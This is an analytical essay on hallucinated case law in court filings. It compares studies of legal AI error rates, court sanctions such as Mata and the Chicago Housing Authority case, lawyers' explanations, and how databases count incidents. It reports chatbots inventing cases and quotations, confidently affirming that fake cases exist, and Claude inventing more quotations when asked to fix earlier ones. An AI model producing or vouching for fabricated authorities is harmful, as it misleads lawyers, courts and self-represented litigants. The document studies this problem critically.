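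Abstaining has a similar drawback. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) observes that a system can avoid hallucination entirely by refusing every question, so it should be judged by how many questions it can answer without making anything up. A legal research tool that cited only decisions it could confirm would sometimes miss an obscure but useful ruling. Demir argues that a wrong citation is the more serious mistake because it can end up in a court filing, while an unnecessary refusal only requires a lawyer to do one more search.

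## How often do models get legal authority wrong?

A hallucination rate is the share of a model's citations or answers that are hallucinated. Published rates for legal work range from about 1% to 88%. Some of that spread comes from differences between models, but much of it comes from what the researchers asked and what they counted as an error. Of four studies that appeared between 2024 and October 2026, only one directly measured how many of the cited cases do not exist, which is mainly what a lawyer with a draft brief wants to know.

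### Questions about randomly chosen cases

The best-known high figures come from *Large Legal Fictions*, which tested general-purpose models from 2023. The researchers sampled 5,000 published decisions from each of the three levels of the federal courts, spread across years and regions. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 14 kinds of question about these cases, in more than 800,000 queries. The easiest questions were whether a case existed, which court had decided it, what its citation was and who wrote the opinion. For harder questions, the models had to provide a quotation, name another case that the opinion cited, or state its central holding.

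The researchers could check the models' answers against recorded ones for nine kinds of question. On these questions, GPT-4 answered falsely 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%, with GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 in between. Refusals did not count as hallucinations, but the models rarely refused. They did best when asked whether a case existed, partly because they tended to say yes about any case and every case in this test was real. ChatGPT also said yes when Schwartz asked it whether Varghese was a real case.

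The other five kinds of question had no recorded answer. The researchers asked each of these twice, with some randomness in the model's output, and used GPT-4 to look for contradictions between the two answers. A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but the method misses wrong answers that agree, so it gives only a minimum error rate. For central holdings, that minimum was 63%.

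The true figure may be much higher. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) checked 300 of these answers about central holdings, one per case, against Westlaw. They deliberately favored answers that passed the contradiction test. That test had marked 185 of the 300 (62%) as hallucinated, but they could confirm only 42 as correct, which puts the share of wrong answers at 86%.

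Errors were most common for trial-court decisions and least common for Supreme Court decisions. Three of the four models did much better on roughly the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court decisions than on the rest. This fits the idea that models recall a fact better when their training text repeats it often. But prominence does not explain every result. Among appeals courts, the models did worst on the one for the District of Columbia, which lawyers generally consider the most influential.

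The researchers also asked questions with a false premise, such as what year the Supreme Court overruled a case that it had never overruled. The models often supplied a year. Llama 2 almost always rejected the premise, but often by claiming that a real case or justice did not exist. Accepting false premises is a problem because people doing legal research may start with one. Schwartz, for example, wanted support for an argument that courts had already rejected.

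A user could cope with frequent errors if the model were less confident when it was wrong. To estimate confidence, the researchers asked a question repeatedly and measured how often the model gave the same answer. All four models were overconfident. GPT-4 was the most accurate, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points, compared with 6 for PaLM 2. This made its errors harder to detect by checking whether it repeated the same answer.

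The researchers chose the cases at random, so many were obscure. A model that drafts a brief chooses the cases itself and can cite mostly famous ones. The 58% figure therefore can't be taken as the share of citations that would have been false in a brief written by GPT-4.

### Legal research products

By 2024, the main legal publishers were selling research tools that searched their own databases before answering. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters said that searching first "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these claims on Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4 without a database.

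The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them before the test, so they could not later select the ones that made the products look bad. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular place or time, 30 were about simple facts of a case, and 22 had a false premise. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source for a claim the source did not support. They classed an answer as incomplete if it was a refusal or was correct but had no citations.

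Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and answered 65% accurately. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on about 33% and answered 42% accurately. Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on about 17%, but more than 60% of its answers were incomplete. Excluding incomplete answers, the hallucination rate was about 21% for Lexis+ AI, about 44% for Westlaw's tool, and more than 40% for Ask Practical Law AI. All three still hallucinated less often than GPT-4.

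In one exchange, the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool returned Luther v. Locke, with a citation that leads to a real decision by a different judge. Anyone who checked only that the citation led to a real case might have missed the error.

The vendors and the researchers disagreed about whether such an answer is a hallucination. When LexisNexis released a new version of its tool in 2024, it wrote that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". By that standard, a link to a real decision is never a hallucination, whatever the tool claims about the decision. One Thomson Reuters executive also seemed to reserve the word for invented cases, statutes and regulations, though another applied it to any plausible but completely false response. Magesh and colleagues replied that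 a tool could link to Brown v. Board of Education in answer to every question and still count as hallucination-free under the narrow definition. They added that a real case cited for the wrong point may be more dangerous than an invented one because it is harder to spot.

Their argument justifies counting both kinds of error, but a lawyer still needs a separate rate for each, because a quick lookup catches only the invented cases. The 17% to 33% range combines both with plain misstatements of law, so it does not measure how often these products invented cases. The vendors had not published evidence that would show this either.

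The researchers at first tested only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, because the company refused three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research and granted it only after the first results came out. Ask Practical Law AI searches guidance written by the company's editors, not the full body of case law, so it could not have answered some of the questions well. Magesh and colleagues point out that the company marketed this guidance for general legal research. The limited collection excuses incomplete answers, but it is a poor excuse for false ones, since the tool could have declined to answer.

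The questions were also harder than typical research, because the researchers wanted to find errors that searching does not prevent. The figures are old, and LexisNexis released its new version soon after the researchers finished testing the old one in April 2024. Yet in June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gave 17% to 33% as the hallucination rate for such tools. These products still cause trouble in court. Demir cites an October 2026 order from a federal court in New York about filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. We cannot tell from one order whether the rate has changed since 2024.

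### Citations in drafted documents

Liu and colleagues came closest to measuring what went wrong in Mata. They collected court filings that contained AI hallucinations and inferred prompts that might have produced them. One prompt is a request for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation against waiving a plaintiff's court fees. It includes her reasons and an instruction to cite relevant cases. The researchers gave the same 92 prompts to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had at some point been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The responses contained more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free collection of American court decisions.

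The researchers counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the volume and page belonged to a case with a different name. Varghese would have counted. The false quotation from Tseng would not, nor would In re Rimstat, a real decision that the Varghese text cites on the wrong subject. Because their count leaves out such errors, the researchers call their rates a conservative lower bound.

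Their definition is broad in one respect, though, because it counts a citation as a mismatch even if the model names the right case and gets only one digit of the volume wrong. Human lawyers make the same mistake. Liu and colleagues found more than ten small errors in citations and quotations in appellate briefs from before ChatGPT, including a reference to volume 216 that should have been to volume 276.

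The hallucination rate, or how often a model invented or mismatched citations, was around 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models and fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model, from mid-2024. It then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. The researchers estimated by bootstrapping (repeatedly redrawing samples from the results) that a gap this large between the best GPT-4o model and GPT-5.1 was very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001).

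That level of confidence may be too high. The experiment produced roughly 1,000 citations per model on average, so 1.23% is only about a dozen errors. Liu and colleagues do not say whether they redrew whole documents or single citations. If the errors came mostly from a few documents, redrawing single citations would make the gap look more certain than it is. The prompts may also overlap, because the two that the researchers print concern the same plaintiff and the same kind of objection, with different facts. The fall from 25% is too large for these problems to explain. The later rise is probably real too, but its size is less certain.

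It is also unclear why the rate rose. Newer models cite more cases per document and choose less famous ones. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 later citations, while the median for one GPT-4o model was 105. But obscurity alone cannot explain the pattern. Although the results of *Large Legal Fictions* suggest that lesser-known cases should bring more errors, the GPT-4o models cited the widest range of cases and had the lowest rates.

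Liu and colleagues do not say whether the models could search the web as they wrote. If the models could not, the rates describe what they recalled from training, and a chatbot that looks cases up might invent fewer. If they could, GPT-5.1 still made one error in every 15 citations. The prompts also came from filings that had already gone wrong, and some of those filers may have been asking for support that did not exist, so routine drafting could produce a lower rate. OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models, and the 6.57% rate does not describe them.

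### What a rate means for one brief

A rate of 6.57% may sound tolerable, but a brief usually contains many citations, and a single invented one can bring a penalty. Suppose that each citation has the same chance *p* of being fabricated, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 citations in a brief are genuine is (1 − *p*)²⁰, so the chance of at least one fabrication is:

1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰

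This gives a brief with 20 citations about a 22% chance of containing at least one fabrication with the best GPT-4o model, and 74% with GPT-5.1. At the 25% rate of early GPT-3.5, the chance would be 99.7%. Going from 20 citations to 40 at an unchanged rate of 1.23% would raise the chance from 22% to 39%, so a model that cites more cases can produce more briefs with fabrications without becoming less accurate.

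The errors in a brief are probably not independent, however, because its citations usually concern the same area of law and often come from the same courts. *Large Legal Fictions* shows that a model's errors depend on the court, the age of the case and its prominence, so the risk may be fairly low for every citation in a brief on a well-known constitutional question and high for every citation in one on a local procedural point. Each citation a model writes also depends on the text before it. If no court has accepted the argument, each request for support may lead the model to invent another case, as happened when Schwartz asked ChatGPT for "more cases".

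When errors bunch together in this way, fewer briefs are affected, but each affected brief contains more errors. Suppose half of all briefs have a 1% chance of error per citation and the other half about 12%, which still averages 6.57%. The share of 20-citation briefs with at least one fabrication then drops from 74% to about 55%. In an extreme case, one brief in ten has a 65.7% chance of error per citation and the rest have none. Only about 10% of briefs would contain a fabrication, but each of those would have around 13.

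So 74% probably overestimates the share of such briefs that would contain an invented case. The share of documents with at least one fabrication would settle the question, but Liu and colleagues report rates per citation. Even if only 10% of briefs contained an invented case, a lawyer who files several a month without checking them would face a serious risk.

### When the right holding is missing

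Demir's October 2026 experiment isolates a different mistake, in which a model chooses the wrong authority because the right one is not available. It uses CaseHOLD, a set of multiple-choice questions made from American court opinions. Judges often follow a citation with a short note of what the cited case held. Each question shows a passage with that note removed and asks which of five holdings belongs there. The four wrong options are real, similarly worded holdings from other cases.

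Demir added a sixth option, that none of the holdings fits. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, he also replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made the sixth option the right answer. Six text-generating models still chose one of the holdings in these altered questions, from 38% of the time for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to 86% for OpenAI's older GPT-4o-mini. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 did so 81% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna 67%.

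These models usually identified the correct holding when there was one. On the original questions, which always included a correct holding, Gemini chose it 88% of the time and Claude Haiku 75%. They abstained on fewer than 8% of the questions that had a correct holding. But users could not have taken a model's stated confidence at face value. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna gave an average confidence of 91% for the holdings it chose when none was correct. Treating every answer below 90% confidence as an abstention reduced its wrong choices, but finding such a threshold requires questions with known answers.

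Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong holding on 30% of the questions that had no correct option, but abstained on 26% of the questions that had one.

The 38% to 86% range does not show that most citations from current models are false, because the models wrote no citations in this test. Every option was a genuine holding, so they could not invent a case, and the replacements were chosen for their similar wording. Demir also decided how often the right answer would be missing, and nobody knows how often that happens in ordinary research. Most of the generative models were small and inexpensive. All ran without search, and those with adjustable reasoning used the lowest setting above none, which limits how much they work through a problem before answering. Larger models with more reasoning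 might abstain more often, though Demir notes that additional reasoning does not reliably help.

The result still matters for legal research, because a model that cites the closest search result when it finds no exact match would put a misrepresented authority into a brief. Liu and colleagues did not count that kind of error.

### Why the figures do not form a trend

| Study | What the researchers tested | The rate is a share of | What counted as an error | Result |
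|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Large Legal Fictions* | Four general models from 2023 | Answers about randomly chosen real cases | A false answer | 58% to 88% |
| Magesh and colleagues | Three legal research products in 2024 | Answers to 202 research questions | A false statement or an unsupportive source | 17% to 33% |
| Liu and colleagues | Eight default ChatGPT models, up to late 2025 | Case citations in drafted documents | A case that does not exist, or a name and citation that do not match | About 25%, falling to 1.23%, then 6.57% for GPT-5.1 |
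| Demir | Six generative models in October 2026 | Questions with no correct holding | Choosing a holding anyway | 38% to 86% |

Arranged by date, these results show errors falling from over half to almost nothing by 2024 and then rising sharply in 2026, mostly because the studies asked different questions. GPT-3.5, for example, answered falsely more than 58% of the time in *Large Legal Fictions*, where the researchers chose the cases, but only about 25% of its citations failed in the drafting experiment, where it could choose famous ones. The two teams may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

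A tool's error rate also depends on whether it is measured per claim or per answer. Magesh and colleagues marked a whole answer as hallucinated if any part of it was false. If each answer made five claims, and each claim had an independent 4% chance of being false, about 18% of answers would contain an error.

Researchers also disagree about which errors to include, and UNC Law Library says there is still no settled classification. A LexisNexis representative quoted by the library distinguishes four errors: a fictional citation, a fictional case name attached to a real citation, a fictional quotation from a real case, and a fictional holding attributed to a real case. Liu and colleagues counted the first two. Magesh and colleagues' definition covers all four, as well as false statements of law unrelated to any citation. Demir's test comes closest to measuring only the fourth.

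Comparisons within each study are much safer, because the questions and the definition of an error stay the same. On the same 202 questions, products that searched a legal database made fewer errors than GPT-4 did without a database. On the same 92 prompts, every later result that Liu and colleagues report was far better than GPT-3.5's, but the newest model was not the most reliable.

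## Why do lawyers and litigants file citations they have not checked?

When Avianca's lawyers wrote in March 2023 that they could not find his cases, Steven Schwartz did not conclude that the cases were fake. Castel recorded his later testimony that he had falsely believed ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own". He thought the program had found Varghese somewhere and that the decision might be unpublished, under appeal or hard to access. He had never used ChatGPT before this case and knew of it from press reports and his family.

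A lawyer who thinks he is using a search engine has little reason to ask whether a result exists. But Schwartz's guesses did not fit the citation he had, which pointed to a page in a printed volume. An unpublished case would not normally appear in one. Schwartz also knew of free websites where anyone can enter a citation and read the decision. He said he had found two of ChatGPT's other cases on Fastcase, his firm's research service. That may have reassured him about the rest, though Castel records no testimony that it did.

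Castel called it "highly dubious" that Schwartz still believed the cases were real until the order of 4 May, given the warning signs he had seen by then. Schwartz's belief can explain the March brief at most, not the April affidavit.

### Asking the chatbot to confirm its own cases

According to Schwartz's final account, ChatGPT did assure him that Varghese was real and available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, but too late to cause either filing. Another lawyer could easily ask the same question before filing, and the answer would be almost useless as evidence that the case exists.

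A check helps only if its result is likely to be different when the case is fake. ChatGPT produced its reply the same way it had produced the citation. Anything it had already written about Varghese in that conversation was part of the input, which made a consistent answer more likely. The models tested in *Large Legal Fictions* also tended to say that a case existed whether or not it was real.

Suppose a lawyer has 100 real cases and 100 fake ones, and the chatbot says "yes, it exists" about 98 of the real ones and 90 of the fake ones. Of the 188 cases it confirms, 98 are real, or 52%. The lawyer started at 50% and has learned almost nothing. Now suppose a database finds 95 of the real cases and, through some coincidence of names, one of the fake ones. A case it finds is then about 99% likely to be real, and a case it does not find only about 5% likely. (All these numbers are invented.)

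Asking a chatbot again in a fresh conversation whether a case exists can expose a contradiction, but two matching answers do not prove that it does. A chatbot that can search the web may find the actual decision, but the lawyer should still open it, because the decision, not the chatbot's answer, is the evidence that the case exists.

### Lawyers who knew about hallucinations

In January 2025, a jury awarded $24 million against the Chicago Housing Authority over two children who had suffered brain damage from lead paint in one of its apartments. The authority's lawyers, from Goldberg Segalla, challenged the verdict in March. At trial they had repeatedly suggested that the lead might have come from elsewhere, such as the soil, although Judge Thomas Cushing had barred that theory unless an expert supported it. Their motion cited a nonexistent decision, Mack v. Anderson, as allowing such evidence.

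Danielle Malaty, a partner who had been licensed to practice law in Illinois for eleven years, had drafted parts of the motion with ChatGPT. As Cushing recounts in the Circuit Court of Cook County's *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (2025), she said she knew that ChatGPT could hallucinate, but not that it could invent a citation complete with a case name and publication details. The general warnings about incorrect "answers" did not rule out that misunderstanding. But lawyers at the firm, including Malaty, had published articles warning others not to accept AI output without verifying it. Following that advice would have protected her regardless of what she believed about citations.

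Malaty also counted on other partners to review her draft. Larry Mason, who signed the motion, said he had reviewed it for typos and factual accuracy, and that nobody expected him to check more than 58 cases. He had avoided the law on other sources of lead because he kept losing that argument. He also pointed to the firm's ban on AI. But the firm told the court in a letter that, five days before the filing, it had replaced the ban with a rule that lawyers must meticulously review AI output.

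Apparently none of the partners tried to look Mack up. Even without a database, they could have noticed that the motion attributed the decision to the Supreme Court but cited the reports of the Illinois Appellate Court, a lower court. Mason objected that he could not have read every case. Cushing answered that a reasonable inquiry would at least include reading a newly discovered, favorable case on the central dispute of the trial.

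The lawyers' conduct after the discovery is harder to explain. The children's lawyer reported in May that Mack did not exist. At a hearing 58 days later, Mason told Cushing three times that the problem was a single case. The children's lawyer then identified fourteen places where the motion cited cases for things they did not hold. For example, the motion claimed that the court in Barry v. Owens-Corning had approved a reduction in damages, but that court had refused one. Cushing concluded that Mason had apparently still not read the cases, and noted the more troubling possibility that the firm had read them and kept quiet. The firm attributed only two of its errors, both invented cases, to AI, so the origin of the others is unclear.

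A Louisiana lawyer named Wilkins used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to write a brief in a personal injury suit against the retailer Lowe's. A law clerk reviewed the draft and found hallucinated quotations. Wilkins told Claude about the errors, asked it to correct them, and filed the new version without review. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) reproduces part of Judge Jerry Edwards's order of 18 May and takes its title from his description of what happened next. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported that Edwards caught seven quotations that either did not appear in the decisions cited or misrepresented them.

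Wilkins knew about the problem because his clerk had just shown it to him in his own draft. He seems to have treated the errors as slips that the program could fix once someone pointed them out. But if the real decision contains no sentence that supports the argument, there is no correct quotation to substitute, and the only honest correction is to remove the quotation and perhaps the argument too. A request for a corrected quotation can therefore produce another fabrication, much as Schwartz's request for "more cases" did.

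Even a previous penalty may not make a lawyer check citations. In April 2026, a federal judge in Pennsylvania sanctioned the lawyer Raja Rajan for filing invented citations a second time, and Rajan could not give "any valid reason" for not verifying them, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Jersey Lawyer Fined $5,000 for Second Misuse of AI* (2026).

These cases show that a lawyer can know about hallucinations and still file them. We cannot use them to measure how often knowing about the risk prevents such filings, because a lawyer who remembers the danger and checks the brief never appears in a sanctions order. Fortune (2025) called the lawyers in such cases outliers, which may well be right, but cannot be confirmed from cases that include only failures.

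### What lawyers told the courts

In the largest set of explanations, 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, the lawyers most often blamed their assistants. The reporters started with a public database of court decisions on AI hallucinations, kept by the French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin, and then obtained records from dozens of American cases in which a lawyer had formally explained or apologized.

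Some lawyers relied on work done by others. In Florida, a lawyer with no experience of appeals hired a freelance paralegal to draft a brief for a client he was representing for free. He read the draft and filed it without looking up the authorities. A Texas lawyer who still used a dictation phone said that his law clerk had used AI without his knowledge. In *Lafontant v. Coolidge CLK* (2025), a law clerk wrote the first draft. The lawyer who signed it had asked another lawyer to review it and did not check the cases himself. Peter LoDuca relied on Schwartz, his colleague for more than 25 years.

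This arrangement lets everyone assume that someone else has done the reading, and it hides the use of AI from the person who signs. Courts often require an out-of-town lawyer to work with a local one, who may do little more than sign the papers. When Judge Sharion Aycock sanctioned four lawyers in Mississippi in June 2026, she warned against local lawyers acting as a "rubberstamp".

Many lawyers blamed a lack of time. One in Indiana had three days to file a brief and gave the drafting to a paralegal. A firm in Michigan was assembling about 1,500 pages of exhibits for a midnight deadline when, it said, its internet connection failed and it missed errors it would normally have caught. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026) reported that Jason Greaves, who represented a former Homeland Security official, cited "tight time constraints"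 for having Claude draft a motion that contained invented quotations. A deadline is a convincing reason not to read every decision carefully, but a less convincing one for skipping a one-minute search that would show whether a case exists.

Others said they had not known that AI invents legal authorities. A California lawyer gave this reason to an appeals court in 2025, after using four chatbots on briefs. Nearly all the quotations in one of the briefs were false. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases involving lawyers and found the same misunderstanding in many. The excuse has become less believable over time, and Edwards wrote in 2026 that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse".

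Poor access to legal databases does not fully explain why lawyers file unchecked citations. Schwartz's firm had a limited subscription, but he could have looked up Varghese on a free site. Some lawyers with good databases misunderstood what they contained. One in Louisiana said she had verified her citations with Westlaw Precision and had not realized that it included AI-assisted research. A lawyer in Washington, D.C., admitted ignoring a warning from Lexis to double-check the citations its AI tool supplied.

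All of these explanations come from people trying to avoid or reduce a penalty. The outcome in *Mata* depended on whether the lawyers had acted in bad faith, so a lawyer in a similar position has good reason to claim ignorance rather than admit suspicion. Courts sometimes reject the explanation entirely. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) found that a lawyer who had used AI to write much or all of a brief was not forthcoming when asked about it. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court criticized a former federal prosecutor for his lack of candor about a brief with fabricated quotations. When Cushing asked about her trustworthiness, Malaty did not mention that another judge had sanctioned her the day before for about twelve invalid citations.

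An admission deserves more weight when it makes the lawyer look worse. Wilkins could have said only that he had trusted Claude. Instead, he revealed that his clerk had already found invented quotations in its output, so he could no longer claim ignorance. Edwards commended his honesty.

Neither 404 Media nor Pfefferkorn analyzed the explanations of self-represented litigants, people who conduct a case without a lawyer. Pfefferkorn suggests that they use AI because most Americans cannot afford legal representation. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites a finding that low-income Americans get too little help, or none, with 92% of their civil legal problems, so a chatbot may be the only help they have. Their reasons for not checking its citations are much less clear. They may trust the answer, not know how to look up a case, or be unable to tell what a decision means once they find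 it.

### Do people catch the errors?

Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite other evidence that should have cast doubt on it. Researchers cannot measure this bias from sanctions orders, which leave out errors caught before filing. They could measure it in an experiment by giving lawyers drafts with known errors and recording what they do.

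Williams, who works at a New York appeals court, writes that such an experiment needs to measure how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Both rates matter because a lawyer who rejected everything would catch every error but get no benefit from the tool. Researchers have measured these rates for decades in cockpits, control rooms and clinics. Williams also cites a review of more than fifty studies on reliance on generative AI.

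The legal research he discusses did not measure them. Most of it measures how often tools fail, as *Large Legal Fictions* and the test of commercial research products did. In an experiment on contract law, law professors compared AI answers with answers by other professors and generally preferred the AI's. This suggests that experts can find AI-written legal text persuasive, but it does not show overreliance. The professors were judging which answer would be better for students, without a known correct answer, so their preference may have been justified.

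Liu and colleagues planted errors in legal briefs and tested how well AI systems, rather than lawyers, could find them. The system that caught the most errors found 83% of them, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. The systems reliably caught citations to nonexistent cases but were much worse at catching misrepresentations of real ones. Lawyers may also find misrepresentations harder to catch, since checking for them takes more reading, but the study did not test this.

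Williams also knows of no research on whether self-represented litigants can judge the quality of AI-generated legal writing. His evidence does not show what share of invented cases a typical lawyer would catch. He discusses only a handful of legal studies, however, so he may have missed one that tested how well lawyers check citations.

Such a trial should also record what people do after finding an error, because their response affects whether other fakes stay in the brief. Suppose a brief has 20 citations, two of them fake, and a lawyer looks up ten at random. After rounding, she finds both fakes 24% of the time, exactly one 53% of the time and neither 24% of the time. If she removes only the fakes she finds, at least one stays in the brief 76% of the time. If finding one leads her to look up the rest, that happens only 24% of the time. Mason had the equivalent of a first find in May 2025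 but treated that error as the only one.

### Was it the users or the products?

OpenAI had predicted overreliance in the GPT-4 system card, and the court cases can look like proof that users simply trusted the product too much. Judges mostly see the cases this way. Under a long-standing rule, the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its accuracy, however it was produced. Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) identifies this rule as the basis for sanctions. Cushing wrote that "Artificial Intelligence is not the cause of bad legal practice". Judge Scott Schlegel, a member of the American Bar Association's task force on AI, told the news agency AFP that lawyers should do their job and read the cases.

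Pfefferkorn agrees that lawyers bear this duty but thinks companies also have a duty not to oversell their tools or hide the flaws, and that "their marketing shouldn't outgun their disclaimers". Williams quotes a witness for pro bono organizations who told a New York bar hearing that AI tools are "confidently wrong" and "seen as more reliable". Schwartz similarly said that Varghese had seemed authentic to him because it had a case caption, judges' names and detailed facts.

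Marketing also affects how much time people expect to spend. Thomson Reuters' *Lessons learned from infamous ChatGPT lawyers*, a promotional page aimed at small firms, says that professional-grade AI can save a lawyer up to 240 hours a year and that courts increasingly require lawyers to verify AI-generated citations. Suppose a lawyer files 30 briefs a year with 20 citations each and spends ten minutes checking each citation. The checking takes 100 hours. If the 240-hour figure does not already allow for that, the maximum saving drops to 140 hours. Lawyers who bought the tool to relieve an impossible workload will be tempted to skip the checks.

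The two positions are partly about different questions. The signature rule determines who is accountable to the court, and that may not be the person who relied on the AI. In the Chicago case, Malaty used ChatGPT but paid nothing, because the Illinois rule applies only to those who sign. Mason, who called the use of AI to draft a brief "abhorrent", had to pay $10,000. Williams distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is acting on a tool's output. Mason relied on ChatGPT without trusting it or knowing that anyone had used it. His mistake was trusting his partners too much, so "overreliance on AI" describes it poorly.

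Lawyers were signing papers they had not properly read long before ChatGPT. If they copied a colleague's citation without checking it, the case might have been outdated or irrelevant, but it usually existed. The same habit is more dangerous with a chatbot, which can invent cases. An invented case still reaches the judge only if everyone who handles the brief fails to look it up, so the chatbot's developer and the people who handled the brief can each truthfully say that the other could have prevented the harm.

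The cases suggest that better warnings alone would not solve the problem. Wilkins had a more specific warning than any company could have printed on its website, and the lawyer in Washington ignored the one that Lexis gave. Internal rules can fail too. Williams notes that in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, the case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi in which Aycock sanctioned the four lawyers, one firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output. A lawyer filed hallucinations anyway.

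It is harder to say whether product design made people check less. Only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases identified the AI tool. ChatGPT was involved in 18 of these, Westlaw's tools in six, Claude in five, and several other products in the rest. No single company's design therefore accounts for the problem, but to tell which product encourages the most carelessness, researchers would need to know how many lawyers use each one and how often it errs. To isolate the effect of design, they could give lawyers the same draft with the same planted errors and deadline, and vary only its presentation. Some lawyers would see a plain chatbot answer, others a warning beside each unconfirmed case, and others a draft labeled as a colleague's work. If lawyers missed as many errors in the colleague's draft as in the chatbot's, that would support Cushing's view that the fault is an old one. If the warnings greatly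 increased checking, vendors would find it harder to blame their customers.

The argument for blaming the user is weakest when the user has no lawyer. Federal Rule 11 also applies to unrepresented parties, and where a judge applies the model rule that New York's courts adopted in 2026, they are expected to understand a tool's limits and review its output carefully. But these litigants have no legal training and no clerk or partner to catch a mistake. Telling them to read the cases is still sound advice, but someone who cannot tell a holding from the losing side's argument may read a decision and still misstate it.

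## How many court filings have been affected, and how far can the count be trusted?

By October 2026, Damien Charlotin had listed about 2,200 court matters in which someone relied on material that an AI system had apparently invented or distorted. Journalists, researchers and judges quote his database. It is a good guide to how often courts have written about the problem, but a much poorer one to how often the problem occurs, because a filing normally gets onto the list only if someone notices the error, a judge writes about it, and Charlotin learns of the decision.

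### What counts as a case

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI in more than a passing way and finds, or at least implies, that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not normally enough. Charlotin does include some cases where nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI, which he calls a judgment call. He does not try to list every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

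One entry can cover many errors. The entry for Mata lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented decisions. Not every entry involves a fabricated citation. Demir notes that in 933 of the 2,203 matters listed in October, someone cited a real authority for something it does not support. The oldest entry dates from April 2023, two months before Castel's ruling. In that case, the electoral court fined a Brazilian lawyer over a submission that included a fable co-written with ChatGPT.

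Charlotin relies partly on readers to send him decisions. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) shared his request for submissions in June 2025, when the database's total had just risen from 138 to 149 in three days. Relying on readers favors courts that publish their decisions online and countries where lawyers know about the database.

He also has a commercial interest in the subject, because he has used the database to develop PelAIkan, a citation checker. TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) describes its paid plans and a free tier of three documents a month. A long list of fake citations helps to advertise such a product. But anyone can download the data and look up the decisions, so this interest is more likely to affect borderline entries than to lead to invented ones.

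### When nobody admits using AI

In Nash v. Director of Public Prosecutions, an Australian appeal from May 2023, the court found that a man representing himself had cited fictitious authorities. It said he might have had help with some of his submissions, "perhaps, from an artificial intelligence program such as Chat GPT". Charlotin's entry for the case lists the AI tool as "Implied".

Many entries rest on this kind of inference. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, analyzed a copy of the database downloaded on 12 October. Of 587 American entries involving lawyers, 321 listed the tool as "Implied" and another 145 as "Unidentified", which seems to mean that the court referred to AI but did not name a product.

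A judge's failure to find a case does not prove that a chatbot invented it. In Slaw's *Does This Case Really Exist?*, a law librarian who tracks down missing cases writes that the usual problem is an incorrect citation, such as a misspelled name or a wrong number. Some older decisions are real but appear in no online database or printed series. But Liu and colleagues describe fabricated citations as rare before language models, though they found one from 2009. Several untraceable cases in one brief, all closely fitting its argument, are therefore strong evidence of AI use. A single wrong number or misdescribed holding is much weaker evidence, because lawyers made those mistakes before AI.

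Doubts about individual entries could change the total considerably, but leaving out all 321 "Implied" entries would still leave 266 American cases involving lawyers. Researchers who need firmer cases have to select them, as Adam Feldman did when he reviewed 100 recent American entries involving lawyers. His stricter sample kept only cases with a meaningful connection to AI, a final outcome and enough information about how the lawyer responded, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *After the Hallucination* (2026).

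### What other lists find

UNC Law Library compared three American counts in early June 2026. Charlotin had counted 1,058 cases, while Lexis had put warnings about suspect citations on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797. The counts were close for federal courts, at about 720 for Charlotin, 673 for Lexis and 645 for Westlaw. They differed more for state courts, at about 340 for Charlotin, 216 for Lexis and 152 for Westlaw. The federal figure therefore looks fairly reliable, but the state figure depends heavily on who is counting and where they search.

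These totals do not show how many cases appear on more than one list. With the overlap, we could roughly estimate how many cases both lists missed, using a method biologists use to count animals. If Charlotin and Lexis shared 800 cases, for example, the estimated total would be 1,058 × 889 ÷ 800, or about 1,176. That would probably still be too low, because a decision that is easy for one person to find is usually easy for another. It would also cover only decisions that mention the problem, not errors that everyone missed.

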